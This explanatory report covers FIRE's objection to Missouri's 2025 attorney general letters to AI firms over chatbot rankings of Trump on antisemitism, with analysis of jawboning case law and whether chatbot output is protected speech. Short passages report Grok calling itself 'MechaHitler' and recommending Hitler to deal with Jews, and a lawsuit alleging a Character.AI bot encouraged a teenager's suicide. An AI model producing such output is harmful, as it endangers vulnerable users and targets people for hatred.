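# FIRE under Greg Lukianoff and Missouri's 2025 probe of AI chatbots

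## What did Missouri's attorney general demand, and on what evidence?

On 9 July 2025 the office of Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to ask for records of how they had designed and trained their AI chatbots. A conservative group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey's office treated the answers as a possible breach of state consumer-protection law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech nonprofit, objected that a state official was pressuring private companies to change their products' answers about a politician.

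FIRE began defending speech on university campuses in 1999 and expanded its work to free expression in general in 2022. Its president and chief executive, Greg Lukianoff, is a lawyer who co-wrote *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018) with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Lukianoff does not seem to have commented on the Missouri letters under his own name, but FIRE criticized them in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, which treats a chatbot's output as the expression of the engineers who build it and the users who prompt it.

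Bailey is a Republican who has since left the post. According to *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri’s top lawyer threatens*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report in The Forward, he had made his name by attacking what he saw as liberal bias in media and technology, and had sued over abortion, gender-affirming care and diversity programs. Missouri had also sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts.

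Both sides in this dispute talk about censorship, which obscures the fact that the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government, not private companies. Companies may publish one-sided political material without owing any politician equal treatment. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, pointed out that even a chatbot that its maker had deliberately turned against Trump would not violate his freedom of speech, and that the chatbots had suppressed nothing he said. Bailey needed a different legal basis, and he chose the law against false advertising.

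### The test behind the letters

The evidence came from a single question that researchers at MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, put to six chatbots on 23 June 2025. They asked the chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to ...". The group published the results three days later (MRC Free Speech America, 2025).

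| Chatbot | Trump's place | Reasons in the answer, as MRC reported them | Training data runs to | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Last | Remarks that critics took as playing down white supremacist antisemitism | January 2025 | On |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Last, with Biden first | Equivocation over far-right violence; Biden's national strategy against antisemitism | October 2023 | On |
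| Meta AI (Meta) | Last, with Biden first | "Overreach" in threatening Harvard's tax-exempt status | August 2024 | On |
| Grok (xAI) | First | US embassy's move to Jerusalem; the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states | February 2025 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | First | The same two policies; an order protecting Jewish students | July 2024 | Off |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | No ranking | Declined to answer | April 2023 | On |

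MRC took the training dates from the chatbots themselves, which often get such dates wrong. A more serious problem is that all three chatbots that put Trump last supplemented their training data with web search, while DeepSeek ran without it and MRC does not list Grok among the chatbots that searched. Five rankings are too few to show whether the split reflects the politics of the companies, as MRC's vice president Dan Schneider assumed when he urged the others to "put aside their partisanship", or whether each chatbot was drawing on recent news.

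The question also lacks a criterion. A president's record on antisemitism could mean his policy toward Israel, his rhetoric, his handling of the far right, or the number of incidents during his term. (MRC pointed to Anti-Defamation League counts that rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, mostly under Biden.) Four of the answers mentioned Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. MRC calls the usual reading of that remark a hoax, because Trump went on to say that neo-Nazis "should be condemned totally". Two of those four answers, from Grok and DeepSeek, still put Trump first, so the chatbots reached different rankings from much the same material.

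MRC's complaint is strongest against Meta AI, which had little basis for ranking Biden first. According to its own answer, the search results contained no direct information on his stance.

One prompt per chatbot establishes only what that product wrote on one day in response to one wording. Chatbots generate text partly by chance and their makers update them often, so a second run can come out differently. The cause of a low ranking also can't be determined from the text alone. It could be the mix of writing in the training data, later tuning by the company, that morning's search results, or a defensible reading of the record. JTA's own attempt in July shows how quickly the information available to a chatbot can change. ChatGPT's answer cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his charge that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal, and his use of the slur "shylock" for bankers.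 Trump had used the slur only days earlier, after MRC ran its test.

A more careful rerun partly supports MRC's finding. The technology writer David Strom, in *How NOT to test AI models*, reported that a developer, Bob Matsuoka, had run hundreds of prompts through various chatbots. Matsuoka used four styles of question and three ways of identifying the presidents (last names alone, with party, with years in office), and he repeated each condition. Trump came last or next to last on every model except Grok 3, which put him first. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that MRC had not tried, declined the original wording but produced detailed rankings once Matsuoka supplied historical records and criteria. Strom meant this as a rebuke to MRC, and his criticism of its method is fair. But Matsuoka's tests could not show whether anyone at the companies had designed the result, which is what Bailey's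 office wanted to know.

### The letter, step by step

The Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025) wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a letter signed by James Lawson, Bailey's acting chief of staff. Lawson opened with a line from Mark Twain about getting the facts first and distorting them afterwards. He then quoted MRC's question and asked how a chatbot "supposedly trained to work with objective facts" could put Trump last. Lawson cited as proof of error the embassy's move to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords, Trump's Jewish family members, and Trump's military and economic support for Israel. None of this addresses the objection in the Gemini and ChatGPT rankings, which concerned Trump's words about the far right.

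Lawson next recalled Missouri's suit over social media. He argued that technology companies had dropped outside fact-checkers and were now bringing them back as chatbots, or "Factcheck 2.0." The companies, he wrote, expect the public to believe that a chatbot gathers facts from the web and presents them without distortion or bias. The legal theory depends on that claim, because a company can misrepresent its product only if it has represented it in some way. Lawson quoted no advertisement, web page or terms of service in which Microsoft promised this.

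He cited the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act (MMPA), the state's consumer-protection statute, as his authority. Its core section, *Unlawful practices, penalty* (Missouri Revised Statutes, 2022), outlaws deception, misrepresentation and unfair practices "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". The attorney general's rules under the act, *Fraudulent and Omissive Acts and Practices* (Missouri Secretary of State, 2002), define deception as any practice with the "tendency or capacity to mislead" and require no intent to deceive. *State AG Angry That AI Doesn't Love Trump More* (2025), a hostile commentary on the legal news site Above the Law, gives a car dealer who lies about a vehicle's accident history as a more usual target.

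Lawson also suggested that Microsoft might lose the "'safe harbor' of immunity provided to neutral publishers" if its results were slanted. He named no statute, but The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating why AI chatbots don’t* took him to mean Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for content that others create. If a user posts a libel on a social network, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. The official text on GovInfo bars anyone from treating the service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", and that provision does not require the service to be neutral.

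Then came four requests:

1. Has Microsoft ever had a policy or practice of designing or coaching its algorithms to disfavor people over their political affiliation or positions, including by choosing inputs for reasons other than accuracy?
2. Has it ever had reason to believe that its algorithms do so in practice?
3. Provide all documents about using the AI system to ban, down-rank, suppress or otherwise obscure any input so as to yield a "deliberately curated response".
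4. Provide all documents and communications about the rationale, training data, weighting or design that led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavorably, including any record of a choice to put certain narratives about the nation's founding ahead of historical fact.

The demand for documents on obscured inputs could cover virtually every document about how a company trains a language model, as The Verge observed. Developers constantly filter training data, if only to remove spam and duplicates.

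### "Voluntary compliance" and the "formal demand letter"

Lawson asked for Microsoft's "voluntary compliance" and for answers at its "earliest convenience". He asked the company to get in touch if it expected to need more than 30 days, which would have run to 8 August. (JTA instead reported a deadline of 23 July.) The Missouri Attorney General's Office took a harder tone in public. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, its press release accompanying the letters, announced a "formal demand letter" and listed what the companies had to provide. *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, a neutral summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, described the same documents as inquiry letters that sought voluntary responses.

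Lawson's wording was the legally accurate one. A demand letter does not by itself compel a reply. To compel one, Missouri's attorney general can use a civil investigative demand, which the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Planned Parenthood Great Plains v. State of Missouri* (2025) described as a subpoena for investigating possible violations of the MMPA. The attorney general must go to court to enforce it if the recipient refuses, and the recipient may ask a court to narrow it or set it aside. To issue one, he need only believe that an investigation would serve the public interest, and he does not have to set out the facts behind his suspicion.

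Bailey won that ruling in April 2025 and used the power that summer. On 27 June, the day after MRC published its test, he announced civil investigative demands to Google and Meta over their treatment of firearms content. The Missouri Attorney General's Office called these compulsory orders a "demand letter" too, in the headline of its announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025). Google and Meta were also among the four companies that received the voluntary request about chatbots less than two weeks later, so they had some reason to wonder how long it would stay voluntary.

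### Copilot, and the other three letters

The letter to Microsoft misstated how Copilot had responded. Lawson wrote that three of the six chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump last and that one had refused to answer. In the MRC post cited in his footnote, Copilot was the chatbot that refused. The fourth request therefore sought records behind a ranking that Copilot did not produce in the only test Lawson cited.

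The Verge, which credited the blog Techdirt with spotting the error, also reported that all four letters put the number of offending chatbots at three, although the office had accused four. In its press release, the office blamed all four products for "deeply misleading answers", but in the next sentence it correctly named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the ones that ranked Trump last. Staff most likely wrote the letters from a template, changing the company and product but not the number of chatbots.

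What is known about the other letters fits that guess. Evotek's *Missouri AG Probes Google AI for Alleged Political Bias*, a weak source because it is a paraphrase on a minor technology site, reports that the letter to Google has the same Twain line, legal theory, four requests and 30-day deadline. It also reports an added charge that chatbots including Gemini had shown "barely concealed leftist rhetoric" about the founding fathers, American principles and historical dates. The Microsoft letter does not make this charge, but its fourth request still asks about the founding fathers. The press release made the charge too, and Brown pointed out that the office gave no examples. According to FIRE, the office's letter to OpenAI again cited the embassy, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives as evidence that ChatGPT was objectively wrong.

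### Bailey's reasons

Bailey gave his reasons in the press release, and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* could find no interviews that month in which he explained them. "Missourians deserve the truth, not AI-generated propaganda masquerading as fact," he said. He argued that if chatbots deceive consumers through manipulated fact-checking, they violate the public's trust and may well violate state law. He also presented the letters as the next stage of Missouri's fight against censorship, which he said was now "targeted at our President".

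*'Show us the code'*, a sympathetic account in the conservative magazine American Thinker, argues that the platforms have replaced human censors with automated ones and hidden the bias inside neural networks too complex for outsiders to inspect, which leaves open who, if anyone, gets to audit them. The consumer argument is serious, because a company that sold a chatbot as impartial while quietly tuning it toward one party would mislead its customers, and the proof would be in the company's own files. A crude test might then be enough reason to ask for those files. The Court of Appeals had taken a similar view of civil investigative demands, whose purpose is to gather facts or establish that the allegations are unfounded.

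However, Bailey's office wrote as if it had already reached a conclusion. Lawson told Microsoft that its results were "to any reasonable observer, openly biased" in the same sentence in which he asked the company to explain them.

The choice of recipients is also hard to reconcile with a concern for neutrality. Neither DeepSeek nor Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, received a letter. Both companies' chatbots had put Trump first in MRC's test, so neither had done what the attorney general complained of. But a developer can tune a chatbot to favor a politician as easily as to disfavor him, and Lawson's first question, about treating people differently over their politics, would apply in both cases. Above the Law found the omission of xAI especially odd because the company had had to shut Grok down less than 48 hours earlier. The chatbot had begun calling itself "MechaHitler" and, in reply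 to a user's question about Jews, had recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with them.

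## Why does FIRE call the letters unlawful pressure?

An attorney general who dislikes a chatbot's answer cannot order a different one if the answer is protected speech. But he can investigate the company for fraud, and the company must then spend time and pay legal fees even if he finds nothing. FIRE argues that Bailey used the prospect of an investigation to get answers he could not have ordered. Lawyers call this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company to change or suppress speech. It is unlawful when it amounts to coercion. Lukianoff had warned Congress about jawboning in 2024, before Missouri sent its letters. In written answers to Representative Harriet Hageman, which FIRE submitted along with two of its Supreme Court briefs, he listed it among the ways federal agencies might restrain AI.

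In an article on the Missouri letters published after Bailey had left office, FIRE argues that the letter to OpenAI "no doubt" put considerable pressure on the company to revise its outputs. FIRE also argues that the letter served as a warning to every other developer that one politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation. The claim about OpenAI is conjecture, since FIRE cites nothing from the company. Its claim about other developers is easier to believe, because a company can learn from a letter sent to someone else.

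FIRE also describes Bailey as "threatening to investigate" OpenAI. In his letter to Microsoft for the Missouri Attorney General (2025), Lawson invoked the office's authority and asked for documents but did not explicitly threaten to investigate, so any threat was implicit. An implicit threat can still violate the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has explained when in two cases.

### Paperbacks and gun insurance

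The older case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent distributors lists of publications that its members had voted "objectionable" for readers under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The commission could not ban a book or fine a bookseller. In its notices, it thanked the distributor for his cooperation and usually reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what Silverstein had done in response. Silverstein stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers.

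Four publishers sued and won. The Court accepted that Silverstein was "free" to ignore the notices, in the sense that ignoring them broke no law. But Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, so the wholesaler's compliance was not voluntary. Brennan still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor informally if they genuinely want to help him obey a valid law. That exception matters for Missouri because Bailey, unlike the Rhode Island commissioners, was a law enforcement officer.

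In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator with far more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that oversees insurers. In 2017, after a tip from a gun-control group, she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. The insurance broke state law because it covered intentional crimes and the NRA had promoted it without a license.

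In February 2018, a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that month and told them she would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance and paid fines of between $1.3 million and $7 million.

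The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the NRA's claim, finding that Vullo had written in an even-handed tone and had merely done her job as a regulator. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize speech as forcefully as they like, but may not use state power to punish or suppress it. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person would see as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Because the case had not reached trial, the justices assumed that the NRA's account was true, so *Vullo* mainly covers what a plaintiff must allege, not what would prove it.

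To tell persuasion from coercion, courts commonly look at four things:

1. the official's word choice and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory authority
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that the factors are only guideposts. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found the line hard to draw. In *Vullo*, for example, the Second Circuit applied the same four factors and ruled for the regulator, and Sotomayor approved of the factors but rejected the result. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* concluded that the decision left the line unclear.

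FIRE had filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the NRA and endorsing the four-factor test. Bailey was one of more than 20 state attorneys general who also joined a brief urging the Court to rule for the NRA.

### The Missouri letter under the four factors

Lawson's request for "voluntary compliance" helps Bailey somewhat. But Rhode Island's commission had also been polite, and Vullo's letters had only "encouraged" insurers to act. Their mild wording did not protect them. Lawson was also not consistently courteous. He accused the technology industry of a "compulsive need to become an oracle", and two of his four requests begin with the command "Provide all documents". On the same day, the Missouri Attorney General's Office promised to "aggressively push back". A general counsel who read both the letter and that promise would have been unwise to treat the request as optional.

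Bailey had real authority over the companies. Lawson said their activities fell "squarely within my authority" under the MMPA. Such authority makes a request more coercive, because people feel less free to ignore someone who can act on his displeasure. Sotomayor illustrated this by comparing a stern letter from a federal prosecutor with one from an out-of-state school board. But that authority is also Bailey's best defense, because policing consumer fraud is part of his job and, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in *Vullo*, enforcing any law often involves coercion.

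Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago Law School, answered that defense when Platformer asked her about the letters. She said the issue is whether an official uses the threat of his legal powers "as a cudgel" against speech that the government cannot suppress directly. Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation in order to change how a product ranks Trump.

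The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning supports Lakier's answer. The insurers had admitted breaking New York law, and the Court still held that Vullo could not pursue those violations in order to punish the NRA's speech. Bailey had no admitted violation to cite. However, Lakier's answer assumes that Bailey wanted a different ranking. If he only wanted to know whether the companies had misled their customers, he was using his authority for its proper purpose.

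The letter is vague about consequences. Lawson mentioned no fine, lawsuit or civil investigative demand, but he did refer to losing the federal "safe harbor", presumably Section 230. A state attorney general cannot repeal Section 230, but he can argue in court that it does not apply, and a company without its protection faces far more lawsuits. FIRE had counted White House talk of repealing Section 230 among the threats in the social media case that Missouri brought against the Biden administration. So Missouri's own lawyers had good reason to recognize a hint about losing that protection as a threat. Still, Lawson's letter is less definite than the specific bargain Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's.

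There is little evidence of how the AI companies reacted to the letters. Silverstein testified that he had complied to avoid court, and minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned guns into a regulatory and legal matter, but nothing comparable emerged from the AI companies that July. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not reply to Platformer, which could mean fear, indifference or ordinary legal caution. As FIRE noted in one of its briefs, quoting the federal appeals court in Chicago, a threat can be unlawful even if the recipient ignores it. But a plaintiff who can't show that the recipient reacted lacks one of the best kinds of proof.

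The factors leave out what may be Bailey's strongest point, that Lawson never asked anyone to change an answer. Rhode Island wanted books off the shelves and Vullo wanted insurers to drop the NRA, but Lawson asked for explanations and records. FIRE has to infer a demand for different answers. The inference is reasonable, since an official who calls a ranking wrong and asks for every document behind it has made clear which ranking he would prefer. A court might still decline to draw it.

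A company could avoid that difficulty by arguing that the inquiry was the punishment. In her *Vullo* concurrence, Jackson distinguishes censorship, where an official uses pressure to stop speech, from retaliation, where he penalizes someone for having spoken. Under the test she thought likely to apply to retaliation, the plaintiff must show that the speech was a substantial motive for the official's action. The official can then answer that he would have done the same anyway.

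That framework fits the Missouri letters well. Lawson asked for the records behind Trump's ranking in particular, Bailey's office did not write to the two companies whose chatbots had put Trump first, and Bailey called the answers "censorship targeted at our President". His office probably would not have sent the same letters if all the chatbots had ranked Trump first. The argument is weakest on harm, because a retaliation claim needs an "adverse action" and a judge could decide that a request for voluntary answers is too slight to qualify.

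None of this may matter much if nobody sues. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. An attorney general may hope to find internal emails in which employees disparage conservatives, then use them to shame the company into changing its policies. Companies may prefer to appease him quietly, in which case, Douek said, "the formal rule doesn't matter".

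The Court faced a version of this problem in 1963, when it let the publishers sue partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. Nearly sixty years later, Missouri tried to sue over pressure on companies that had not sued for themselves.

### Missouri's own jawboning case

In May 2022 the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana, Eric Schmitt and Jeff Landry, sued the Biden administration over its dealings with social media companies. In January 2023 Bailey took over Missouri's side of the case, which became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Kazaryan and Haek, of the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech, quote the 2023 complaint, which alleged that officials had "coerced, threatened, and pressured" platforms into censoring disfavored views.

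The states had a good deal of evidence. White House staff had demanded the removal of posts "ASAP" and accused a company of "hiding the ball". When platforms moved too slowly on COVID-19 posts, officials publicly accused them of "killing people" and privately raised antitrust enforcement and the repeal of Section 230. At least one platform agreed to adjust its policies. In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, ordered officials to stop much of this contact. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld a narrower order that September. It found that the White House and the FBI had coerced the platforms, and that they and other agencies had become entangled in the platforms' decisions.

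The Supreme Court reversed in 2024, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. To have standing, a person who sues must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Google or OpenAI would more easily show standing if either challenged Bailey's letters, because his office wrote to each company about its own products. A ChatGPT user who feared that OpenAI had softened its answers would be much closer to the position of the *Murthy* plaintiffs.

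The litigation ended in a settlement with a friendlier administration. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump issued an order condemning the Biden administration's pressure on platforms. In March 2026 Catherine Hanaway, by then Missouri's attorney general, announced a consent decree, a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* called it a win for "a wall of separation between tech and state" and said it restrained "the federal government".

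The decree is much narrower than that. According to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, it binds the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Surgeon General. Neither the White House nor the FBI is on the list. The Blaze's *Biden's COVID censorship machine takes a hit* reported that the decree lasts ten years and protects only posts by the plaintiffs, including Missouri and Louisiana officials, on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that officials may still call a post false as long as they do not threaten punishment.

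The decree bars the three agencies from taking any action, "formal or informal, directly or indirectly", to threaten companies with legal, regulatory or economic penalties unless they suppress protected posts, including by altering algorithms. It does not cover chatbots or restrict Missouri. But if Missouri applied the same standard to its own officials, it could not excuse the 2025 letters merely because Lawson had called compliance voluntary.

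### Is Bailey's inconsistency a legal argument?

FIRE calls it a striking irony that Bailey accused the Biden administration of jawboning and then wrote to AI companies about their chatbots' answers. It had made a similar charge more than a year earlier, in its friend-of-the-court brief in *Murthy*. In that brief, FIRE's lawyers, Robert Corn-Revere and Abigail Smith, supported Missouri and urged the justices to uphold the Fifth Circuit's ruling, but they also called the state officials bringing the case "political opportunists".

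Reason's *FIRE Highlights the Blatant Hypocrisy of State Officials Who Decry Government Meddling* summarizes their examples. In July 2023, the day after Bailey welcomed Doughty's ruling, he and six other attorneys general warned Target that its Pride merchandise might violate state obscenity laws. That December he announced a fraud investigation of Media Matters, a progressive group that had criticized X for placing advertisements beside extremist posts. He and Landry then wrote to urge the advertisers to ignore the group's claims. Missouri was also asking the Supreme Court to uphold Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate content. In FIRE's view, the state was claiming a right to do directly what it said federal officials could not do indirectly.

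The charge of hypocrisy does not by itself show that the chatbot letters are unlawful. In the same brief, FIRE defended Missouri's lawsuit despite Bailey's conduct, writing that "being a hypocrite doesn't necessarily make a person wrong." The same reasoning applies to his letters, which are unlawful if they meet the test in *Vullo*, regardless of what he argued in *Murthy*.

But Bailey's history could matter as evidence, because courts read an official's words in context and a retaliation claim depends on motive. The Media Matters investigation is especially relevant because he treated political criticism as possible fraud there too. His part in *Murthy* and *Vullo* also makes it hard to believe that he did not know how a request from a powerful official can work as a threat. This evidence is circumstantial, and he could reply that he was only pursuing what he took to be deception in each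 case.

Bailey could also distinguish the two disputes. Biden's officials wanted platforms to remove other people's posts, often through private messages, while Bailey's office asked companies about their own products and published its letters. Publishing them helps him somewhat, because Sotomayor wrote in *Vullo* that voters are an especially poor check on threats made behind closed doors. But the focus on the companies' own products may hurt him. If a chatbot's answer is the company's own speech, Bailey was pressuring the speaker directly, which the First Amendment forbids at least as firmly as pressure through a middleman.

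### The SMART Act

FIRE's proposed remedy is disclosure. Its SMART Act (Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency) would require federal officials to reveal what they tell an "interactive computer service" about moderating content, and FIRE counts chatbots among these services. In his 2024 answers to Congress, Lukianoff similarly recommended mandatory transparency when federal agencies deal with AI. Tuccille (2025) reported in *5 Legal Reforms To Consider as Government Officials Lean on Critics* that in November 2025 FIRE also proposed laws to reduce the power of the Federal Communications Commission.

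The SMART Act would not have applied to Bailey, because he was a state official. FIRE indirectly acknowledges this gap by calling for similar state laws. Even a Missouri version would have revealed little about the original letters, since Bailey had announced them in a press release and posted all four. Disclosure works best against private pressure, such as what Missouri uncovered in *Murthy*, where the public learned what officials had written only because the states sued. In the chatbot case, disclosure would mainly have revealed any later replies from the companies and any calls or meetings in which the attorney general's staff explained what they would accept.

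## Is a chatbot's ranking protected speech, or can it be consumer fraud?

If ChatGPT's ranking is protected speech, Missouri can't punish OpenAI for it, just as it couldn't punish a newspaper for an editorial that put Trump last. FIRE argues that the ranking is protected because AI is a tool of expression, and the people who build and use it keep their First Amendment rights in what it produces. This argument doesn't depend on chatbots having rights.

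FIRE made this argument in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal*, dated 23 June 2025. It says developers make expressive decisions when they select training material, reinforce some kinds of answer and fine-tune the model. It compares them to the organizers of a Boston parade. In 1995 the organizers persuaded the Supreme Court that a state could not make them include a group they did not want, because the choice of marchers shapes the message. FIRE adds that users also express themselves through their prompts.

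The obvious objection to treating a chatbot's output as protected speech is that no person chose the words. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that a chatbot's output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. The Florida case was the first in which a judge had to take that objection seriously.

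### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

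On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it first had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway thought the company had not explained how the two were alike.

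Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts taking a particular position simply carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a company that relies on an AI tool to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway wrote that Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

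FIRE replied that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. It also argued that an AI tool never decides on its own what is hateful, because people have trained it to evaluate content. These criticisms are fair. FIRE's complaint that Conway overlooked the developers' rights is less fair, since FIRE conceded in a footnote to its brief that the company had raised only the rights of users.

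FIRE's argument from defamation is harder to answer. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them, and those defamation claims can succeed only if a chatbot's output counts as a statement. Missouri would have a similar problem if it relied on Conway's doubts, because Bailey called the chatbots' answers "propaganda", and it is hard to see how propaganda could express nothing.

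FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in at once because courts tend to keep following early rulings on new technology. Its example was a 1997 decision on Section 230 whose reasoning hundreds of courts later adopted. No appeals court had stepped in by January 2026, when Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filings disclosed no detailed terms and contained no admission of liability.

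*Garcia* is therefore weak authority for either side. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which supported protection for chatbot output, called the ruling a "punt". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that the words "at this stage" would encourage the company's lawyers to try again later in the case. Even a firm ruling from Conway would not have bound a Missouri court.

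### The ranking as speech

FIRE's argument about developers fits some chatbot behavior better than the antisemitism ranking. If Microsoft had a policy of keeping Copilot out of political rankings, Copilot's refusal to answer MRC looks like an ordinary editorial decision. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI decided where ChatGPT should place Trump. OpenAI's staff shaped how ChatGPT handles political questions in general, and the ranking resulted from that and from whatever the web search found that day.

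The argument also carries a risk for the companies. A company that calls the ranking its own deliberate expression comes close to admitting what Missouri suspected, that it curated the result. But if it says that nobody chose the ranking, it faces Barrett's question.

A company can avoid this problem by relying on the rights of the person who asked. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) considers this the strongest argument for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the reader's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock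 fewer books and the public would have less to read. An AI company that fears an investigation over a political answer has the same incentive to offer less.

People wrote the propaganda and the books in those cases, so the rulings don't fully settle whether the First Amendment protects text that nobody wrote. Still, it is hard to accept that such text has no protection. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that the government could then ban chatbots that criticize the administration. FIRE makes the same point about Missouri, arguing that an official who could dictate a chatbot's answers would not need to apply pressure. Courts will probably protect a political ranking in some form, even if they allow more regulation of a companion app for teenagers.

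Treating a chatbot's ranking as protected speech would not end Missouri's case, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A publisher may print a partisan history of the presidency, but it may not advertise the book by falsely claiming that a bipartisan panel of historians wrote it.

### Lukianoff's own position

Lukianoff has written about AI mainly as a tool for discovering knowledge. *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee* (2024) calls regulatory overreach the most chilling threat, because it could let a few people decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", what everyone else may say or ask. Lukianoff also anticipated part of Bailey's later complaint, telling Congress that the ideological bias of the expert class is "often found baked into existing AI". He wanted more competition among developers because, without competing models, the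 country might end up with a mass of supposed official facts that nobody could trust.

In July 2025, the month of the Missouri letters, Lukianoff and Goldstein (2025) argued in *Don't Teach the Robots to Lie* that Colorado and Texas laws against algorithmic discrimination would push developers to train their models to avoid uncomfortable truths. Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of a group by an AI system that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or an insurance policy. In each state, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Colorado punishes violations under its deceptive-practices statute, with penalties of up to $20,000 each. So Lukianoff was already objecting to a consumer-protection statute that he believed would distort what AI systems tell people.

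His April 2026 essay with Adam Thierer, R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, addresses conservatives. The two accept that many models reflect elite biases but reject answering censorship from the left with "a right-coded censorship machine". They want rival models to compete and criticize one another.

None of the three pieces mentions Missouri, and Lukianoff testified 17 months before Bailey's office sent the letters. The warning to conservatives fits Bailey's conduct well, but Lukianoff and Thierer wrote about AI legislation, with Colorado's law as their main example.

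### What Missouri would have to prove

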